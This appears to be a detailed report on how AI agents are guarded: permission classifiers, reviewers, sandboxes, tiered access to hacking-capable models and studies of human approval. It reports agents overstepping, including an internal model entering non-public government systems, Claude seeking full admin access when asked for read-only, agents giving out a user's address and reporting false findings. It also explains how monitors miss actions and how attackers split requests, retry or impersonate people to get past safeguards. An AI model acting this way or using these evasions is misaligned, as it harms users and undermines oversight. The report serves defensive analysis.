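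SA-CUA can release a hidden value if an independent source confirms it. Suppose the user wants a software package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The system works out which name to expect without reading the post, for instance from what the planning model already knows. Conventional software then compares that name with the one in the post. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but can't get a different package accepted by describing it persuasively.

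No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in three sets of tests. In one set, at least one of three attempts succeeded against the unprotected agent on 46.2% of tasks. The protected agent completed 86.2% of the legitimate tasks in that set, compared with 95.4% for the unprotected agent. On 36 harmless OSWorld tasks, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 30.6% with one planning model and to 38.9% with another. Seip and colleagues explain that some tasks depend on information that nobody but its source can confirm. If a user asks an agent to find and buy a laptop with a certain feature, the seller's description may be the only evidence that the laptop has it. Their guarantee doesn't cover confidentiality, so the agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

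They also tried ten of their hardest attacks on Anthropic's models with the company's ordinary safeguards and none of these restrictions. Two worked against Claude Sonnet 5, both emails from a sender impersonating a colleague. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Ten attempts can't show how well Opus 5 would resist an attacker who kept rewriting the message, but the results help explain why many developers would rather improve the model and its automated checks than cover most of its screen.

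## The case for letting agents act under automated checks

The leading coding products now let the agent act without asking and use a second model to stop the few actions that look dangerous. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for most new Claude Code sessions on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud platforms still had to switch it on, but when Anthropic announced the new default, it promised them the same change within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending its use well beyond programming.

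Claude Code's users accept nearly every permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the requests. If the realistic alternative to auto mode is a careless click or no check at all, its automatic check could be an improvement even if it is imperfect. Auto mode also lets agents work for hours without a person, and Anthropic reports that business teams using it submit about 25% more code changes.

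### Which actions get checked

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers and uses a model to judge only the last.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user has chosen always to allow | Fixed rules let them through |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | Fixed rules let them through, because the user can review the changes and reverse them |
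| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and files elsewhere | An action classifier allows or blocks each one |

An action classifier is a separate model that judges each proposed action before it runs. Users could easily bypass it by accident, because many have told Claude Code to always allow any commands in languages such as Python, and such commands can do almost anything. Auto mode therefore ignores these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code-formatting tool. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

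Under the second tier, an agent could write a harmful program into the project folder. If the agent then runs the program, the classifier is instructed to judge what the program does, even if the command that starts it looks harmless. The classifier does not check the program if a programmer later runs it by hand.

The classifier checks each action against more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security, the use of untrusted code or stray passwords, and actions that skip a review or affect other people's work. By default it trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. It then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to act. In one case at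 Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked this because it went far beyond the request.

### What the classifier never reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the tools' output, because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. If the agent tries to follow an instruction in a file to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the action because the user didn't ask for it, even though the classifier never reads the file.

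Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

This design withholds information the classifier needs. If the agent cancels a job by number and the user never mentioned the number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. This gap would be serious for the invoice assistant. The classifier would receive the manager's request to pay the month's invoices and a tool call paying £4,200 to some account, but neither the invoice nor the order. It could block the use of the director's login or the forwarding of the contracts folder, but it couldn't distinguish a correct payment from one to the wrong supplier. The design suits programming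 better, because a dangerous command can often be recognised from the command alone.

A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempted hijack. To succeed, a prompt injection has to get past this scan, get the agent to follow it, and produce an action that the classifier accepts as what the user wanted.

Delegation creates another problem because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, in case something that agent read during the task had compromised it.

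When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to a person. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the software ends the run.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed dangers

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reads the same text again in the second stage and reasons before answering. Because the second stage reviews only flagged actions, it can't catch a dangerous one that the first let through. It reduces false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

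Anthropic measured the share of harmless actions a check blocks (the false-positive rate) and the share of dangerous actions it lets through (the false-negative rate). It used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
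| False negatives, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives, artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 849 harmless actions (0.085 × 9,990) and let through about 0.7 dangerous ones. Using both stages would block about 40 harmless actions but let through about 1.7 dangerous ones. The share of blocks that stop a dangerous action would rise from about one in 92 to about one in six.

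On these numbers, the second stage saves about 809 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it lets through. If each false alarm delays the agent by ten seconds while it finds another route, that saves a little over two hours, which isn't worth a deleted database. The stronger argument for the second stage is that people would switch off a check that raised 849 false alarms. OpenAI similarly says it lets its automatic code reviewer miss slightly more errors than it could because people bypass a check that raises too many false alarms.

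The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about nine misses among 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried changing the instructions to prevent this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

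An agent can also try again after a block. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier will tend to judge similar actions alike, but the risk from retries is still why auto mode needs a limit on repeated blocks.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves each action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is harder to reconcile with making auto mode the default. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had already chosen auto mode for his own work, but points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Some of those people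 presumably reviewed each action carefully before.

### Anthropic's later tests

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. In one study, 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawing only on accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted records in a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

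Anthropic did this analysis itself. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, each mode might have 1,000 sessions, three of them harmful. If the systems flagged 48 manual sessions and 125 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Auto sessions may also run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which could bias the comparison against auto mode.

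Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

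That total probably makes the new version look better than it is, because it includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss nearly 8% of them. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure predicts how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. Anthropic didn't publish a new false-positive rate with the results, so readers can't tell whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless actions than the old one.

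The closest substitute is a figure from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause blocks in 10% of sessions if each session had just 26 checked actions.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is restricted first by a sandbox, which by default lets it edit files only in chosen folders and blocks network access. Codex must ask for approval to go beyond these limits, and since April 2026 a second Codex agent can answer in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other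 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three, so the user gets three questions instead of 720.

The reviewer sees much more than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the user's requests, the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, and it can look up missing facts. Only the agent's private reasoning is left out. A reviewer like this could compare the £4,200 payment with the invoice, but it can also see a persuasive explanation from the agent or text written by an attacker.

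In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that aimed to run hostile code or send data out. The refusal rate for injected actions fell to 90.2% when the tests also included attempts to delete or tamper with data. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to additional misses that weren't serious enough to block. The miss rate of about 10% on overeager actions is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases artificially, while Anthropic's came from real sessions.

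Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also wasn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Like auto mode, Auto-review stops an agent after three refusals in a row. It also stops one after ten refusals in the last 50 reviews, so an agent can't avoid the limit by mixing harmless requests with forbidden ones.

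### Training in place of restrictions

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. They counted an attack as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as leaked data or fraud.

| Models | Attack success without checks | Attack success with automated checks |
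|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop in this test. If the 0.09% covers 720 attempts on each of the three Claude models, it represents two successful attacks in 2,160. Auto-review made a much bigger difference, stopping about two-thirds of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol without checks. The comparison suggests that Anthropic's models are better trained against these attacks, but it can't show that auto mode is a better check than Auto-review.

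Anthropic paid for the test and published the results. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models in the table. They also used their own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared. A system that passed all 72 scenarios could still fail on about 4% of new ones.

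Still, the results without checks are the best evidence for the bolder view that a well-trained model needs fewer outside limits. Resistance learned in training works on any website and with any tool, and nobody has to write policies or hide most of the screen. Trębacz and colleagues want agents to eventually have the same permissions as employees. They wrote in April that this wasn't yet possible, though a footnote suggested it could be as soon as late 2026.

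One difficulty is that attackers can keep trying. On a different benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 gave in to about 0.1% of single attempts, but to 5% or 6% of attackers who could make a hundred attempts and adjust each one. These figures come from an Anthropic engineering post, as summarised in *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells software for controlling agents' connections. Anthropic's engineers conclude that "protection in the model layer will never be 100% effective". They distinguish the likelihood of a failure, which training reduces, from the damage it can do, which depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 jobs but can reach only one folder may pose less risk than one that goes wrong once in 10,000 and can reach the whole company.

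An agent that resists attackers may still overstep when no one is attacking it. Zhang, Li and colleagues found more overstepping under everyday pressures than under planted instructions. Mint reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service after having trouble finding public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. No outsider appears to have been involved, so training against prompt injection would not have helped. By May 2026, a METR database already held 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions.

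### Meta's Sentinel

Meta trains its agent, Muse, to recognise prompt injection, but designs the rest of the system assuming that Muse will sometimes fail to do so. Muse went on sale in the US on 8 September 2026 and handles email, books travel and shops for ordinary users. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, argues that any such agent will make mistakes and sometimes come under attack, however strong its model. Muse therefore works in an isolated part of its own cloud computer, while the security software runs outside that part. Independent models and classifiers inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

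According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), nothing Muse does reaches the internet without approval from a separate system called Sentinel. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow each action, block it or send it to the user. Muse never handles real passwords. As AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* explains, it works with stand-ins, and other software substitutes the real ones as a request leaves the machine. For purchases, a payment company issues a card number that works only once.

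Meta still has Muse ask the user before it sends an email or buys something, so it gives automated judgement less authority than Anthropic does. Users can turn these questions off, sometimes without realising it. The technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling a keyboard through Muse, which accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had set the permission to "Always" but believed Muse would still ask him about offers. According to Mint, Meta replied that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and promised to make the permission request clearer. A check like Sentinel can enforce the permission a user gave, but it cannot detect that the user misunderstood it.

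AI Central, relaying a Reuters report, says employees who tested Muse up to launch week also saw an agent get round its guardrails and expose private photos, and monitoring switch itself off without explanation. A Meta vice-president said that errors were unavoidable and that the whole design was based on safety, security and privacy.

Outside researchers have also found weaknesses, and Meta has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid reports, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. One report concerned a malicious web page that caused Muse to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect that attack and 100 variations of it, but its disclosure includes neither independent confirmation nor a false-positive rate. Isolation also protects users only if the ordinary software that provides it works. The highest-paid report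 was unrelated to the model and revealed a flaw in how the system verified requests, which exposed conversations and access tokens on test machines before the launch. In late September, The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* described another flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's cloud computer. Meta responded by adding a clearer warning to the product.

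An AI reviewer and a fixed rule can catch each other's mistakes. The chipmaker Nvidia tested this by having agents spend a total of nine hours trying to gain write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one request that would have given the agents that access. Nvidia's OpenShell, which enforces fixed policies, rejected the change before it took effect. This was a small test by the company that makes the product, and it worked because someone could state in advance the rule that no agent may write to the repository.

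### Dangerous requests from the user

Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer both give weight to what the user asked for, and Codex's reviewer may approve a risky action because the user explicitly requested it. This lets them catch agents that do more than they were asked to do, but it helps little when the request itself is harmful. In an exercise described by nate, Anthropic's security testers tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with an instruction to send login details to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had no sign that anything was wrong. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only blocking the outgoing connection would have worked.

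By August, Anthropic had put data leaks in a category that auto mode is meant never to approve, even at the user's request. To send secrets or private code outside, a user must run the command personally or leave auto mode. That step may give a tricked employee time to reconsider, but a user who intends harm can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut.

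## The case for limiting who may use the most capable agents

The main safeguard left against such a user is the company running the model, which can refuse harmful requests from the public and reserve the model's most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, mainly with hacking abilities. The skills that let an attacker break into a system also let its owner find and fix its weaknesses, so the companies want trusted defenders to have the strongest tools first.

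Limiting who may use the most capable agents is meant to prevent harm that takes rare skill. It wouldn't stop an office manager from billing customers for goods they never ordered, because any assistant that can write and send an invoice is capable enough to help. Anthropic's hacking safeguards don't cover fraud, which the company leaves to other checks.

### From advice to action

A chatbot can tell a would-be hacker how to look for weak points in a company's network. The hacker still has to run the search, interpret the results, fix broken code and start again at the next company, so the hacker's skill and time limit the damage. An agent with a shell and a browser can do all of this, and copies of it can work on several companies at once.

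Agents also make harmful requests harder to recognise. Someone who asks a chatbot how to rob a particular bank reveals their purpose, but the same attack can be split into tasks that honest administrators do every day, such as scanning a server, testing a password and sorting a database.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. The group had built software that divided each operation into small technical jobs and handed them to copies of Claude, which mostly used hacking tools that anyone can download. The attackers told Claude they worked for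 security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen logins, and decided which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. If every four hours of Claude's work takes ten minutes of an operator's time, one operator could run about 24 attacks at once.

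Outside security researchers doubted that the attack was so autonomous. Anthropic inferred the agent's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to its own service, and it couldn't see any work the group did elsewhere. It also published no network addresses or code samples that other defenders could check. Some of Anthropic's own findings support these doubts. Claude reported obtaining logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. But even if the agent did only half the work, the same operators could still attack about twice as many targets, provided people's time was the limit.

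### How often agents agree to harmful tasks

Before the espionage campaign, researchers had already tested whether agents would carry out malicious tasks. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, gave agents 110 such tasks, including fraud and harassment, that each required several tool calls. Leading models at the time complied with many of them without a jailbreak. A simple jailbreak made them comply more often, and they could still do the tasks.

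Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has more recent figures. Anthropic gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times. It also gave the models 112 harmful tasks to carry out by operating a computer, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic ran all these tests without the additional safeguards it puts around its products.

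| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests fulfilled | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.71% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.71% |

Mythos 5.1 did not refuse about one malicious coding request in ten and one malicious computer task in seven. The tasks differ from AgentHarm's, so the two sets of results can't show how much models have improved. Anthropic also counted refusals rather than completed tasks, so the model might have failed at some of the tasks it didn't refuse.

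In another test, the model clearly had an ability that its refusals kept it from using. Anthropic told a version of Mythos 5.1 with less training against harm to run a simulated social media campaign to discourage people from voting. That version scored 29.5 out of 32, while the finished model refused the task.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only customers Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1. In Fable 5.1, a detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to hacking. A separate model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. In most products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking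 tasks.

Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It published this list for the earlier Fable 5, but the safeguards on Fable 5.1 follow it closely.

| Category | Examples | What the public model does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotaging a power grid | Blocks them |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Blocks them until Anthropic can better establish who is asking |
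| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allows many, blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allows them, apart from false alarms |

The third row contains what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fable 5.1 relaxes the rules in one respect by letting anyone look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have the source code, which attackers often lack.

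Safeguards remain weak against attacks that are split into parts. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. But in four sessions, the testers succeeded by asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the rest. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, Fable added little in these sessions, but the testers used much the same method as the espionage group.

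Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations when it launched in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic opened it first for approved work in the life sciences, where Fable 5.1 also has extra restrictions, and promised access for security work in the near future. It also offers all its enterprise customers Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest fixes for a person to review. These customers get some of the model's defensive value without being able to direct it at someone else's network.

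### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model rated "critical" for hacking ability, the highest rating in its safety framework. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but not with writing exploits. Customers who want more access must apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme. These access levels are as OpenAI described them at the end of November.

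| Level | Who can get it | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised hacking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone with ordinary access | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations approved for defensive work | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations approved for advanced security testing | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

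Blue customers do get fewer refusals from several less capable models, including GPT-6 Sol. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the customer needs Red approval.

OpenAI requires individuals who want Blue to be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Individuals can't apply for Red. OpenAI asks organisations about their security work, and considers how much an applicant could help strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying doesn't guarantee approval. Customers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to their own customers. Even Red customers will have some requests refused.

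These checks address the lie that worked on Claude in 2025, when operators said they worked for security firms and Claude had only their word for it. Under a tiered system, the company checks who the customer is before the conversation starts, and a claim typed into the prompt should not unlock anything. The security key also makes it harder for someone to take over an approved account. But an identity check can't show which network an approved tester will attack next, so the company still has to monitor approved customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

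### What defenders gain and lose

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that attackers will increasingly use AI to work quickly and at large scale, and that trusted defenders need the best models before that happens. The strongest evidence for this approach is the number of flaws that restricted models have found. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of customers on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. With it, they had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

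Everyone who uses Firefox or Linux can benefit from the fixes, including people OpenAI would never approve for Daybreak. The work may also be cheap. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the bug hunt cost $1.2 million, which comes to about $1,300 per Linux flaw.

The benefit depends on how quickly people repair the flaws, and press accounts differ on their progress. The Indian Express reports that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, and that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings along with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had already patched everything. A patch also protects only those who install it, and Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying the patch.

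OpenAI's researchers were also examining some of the world's most widely used software. Nobody is likely to do the same for a hospital's booking system or a small firm's in-house program. The people who maintain such software have to search for its flaws themselves, and the restrictions apply to them. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed by The Vanguard USA.

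This complaint is weaker for code review and patching, which the standard versions of OpenAI's models will help with and which make up most of what a small firm needs. But a defender who has to prove that a flaw is dangerous before anyone will pay to fix it may need a working exploit, which the public models will not write.

Restricting access also gives the companies a lot of power over who is well defended. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers of Astra's full hacking abilities included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It also reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore profits from some of the customers it judges trustworthy, and outsiders can't check its choices. Anthropic's initial limit to US organisations raises a similar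 problem, since a bank in Europe may run the same software as one in New York.

### How long the head start lasts

All these rules depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own computer. The developer then can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often retrain it to stop refusing requests.

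The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the most advanced models at hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second used simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5. Safeguards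 did little to hinder the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, so the true gap could be a little shorter.

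The gap between open-weight and leading models could also widen again. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and UK AISI warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match that jump. If the same gap applied, they would have done so between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, is a stronger open-weight model than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found it well below the newest leading models.

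If open-weight models trail GPT-6 Astra by 4 to 7 months, they would catch up between January and April 2027. That is enough time to fix many flaws, but mainly for customers with full access. At the end of November, a security team with only Daybreak Blue still had the standard safeguards on Astra. If OpenAI doesn't loosen them soon, open-weight models could offer attackers similar abilities before that team can use the less restricted version. OpenAI could make better use of the head start by approving defenders faster.

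Access rules would still do some good after open-weight models had caught up, because not every attacker will use one. The espionage group chose Claude even though it had to deceive the model to get its help. Anthropic detected the group's sustained activity and, over the next ten days, banned its accounts and notified the organisations it had attacked. Anthropic could have done none of this if the group had been running an open-weight model on its own servers.

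Blocking a particular ability makes less sense once a free model has it. Anthropic partly allows for this, because it aims to stop the public from using its models to find flaws only when other widely available models can't find them. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been dangerous, but today it wouldn't help an attacker, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

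Under Anthropic's list, the public version of Claude is meant to block exploit writing whatever other models can do. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped the government testers develop exploits without refusing. A security tester who lacks approval can therefore already get help with this work from a free Chinese model, though the help won't be as good.

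## Whether people can supervise agents by approving their actions

Many restrictions on what an agent may do depend on human approval, the requirement that a person accept a proposed action before it runs. An employee releases each payment in the redesigned procurement system, CaMeL's software prompts the user about an untrusted recipient, and the Rule of Two calls for a person's approval or another reliable check when an agent combines all three risky properties. Approval adds safety only if the person would refuse a bad action, which takes attention and enough knowledge of the task to recognise that the action is wrong.

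### One dangerous command per session

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

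The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which the two disagreed, so the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they were an even weaker backup than expected from their overall score.

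People also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many approval prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The 17% is arguably more worrying, because it means that even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

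Anthropic ran the study while preparing to promote the alternative. The testers were working with code that wasn't theirs, in a test environment where a command that would ruin a company's database does no lasting damage. People guarding their own work would presumably take more care. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in this study, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking probably doesn't explain the classifier's result, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier tests.

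Other features of the study should have helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were plainly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real work may look routine. To match the classifier, people working on their own code would have to be more than six times as vigilant as these testers. Some of them may be, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer checking a change to a database she maintains, but it is still a credible warning about people who answer prompts in the middle of another job.

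### Why people stop reading

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the figure alone is weak evidence of that, because most requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99.9% of them.

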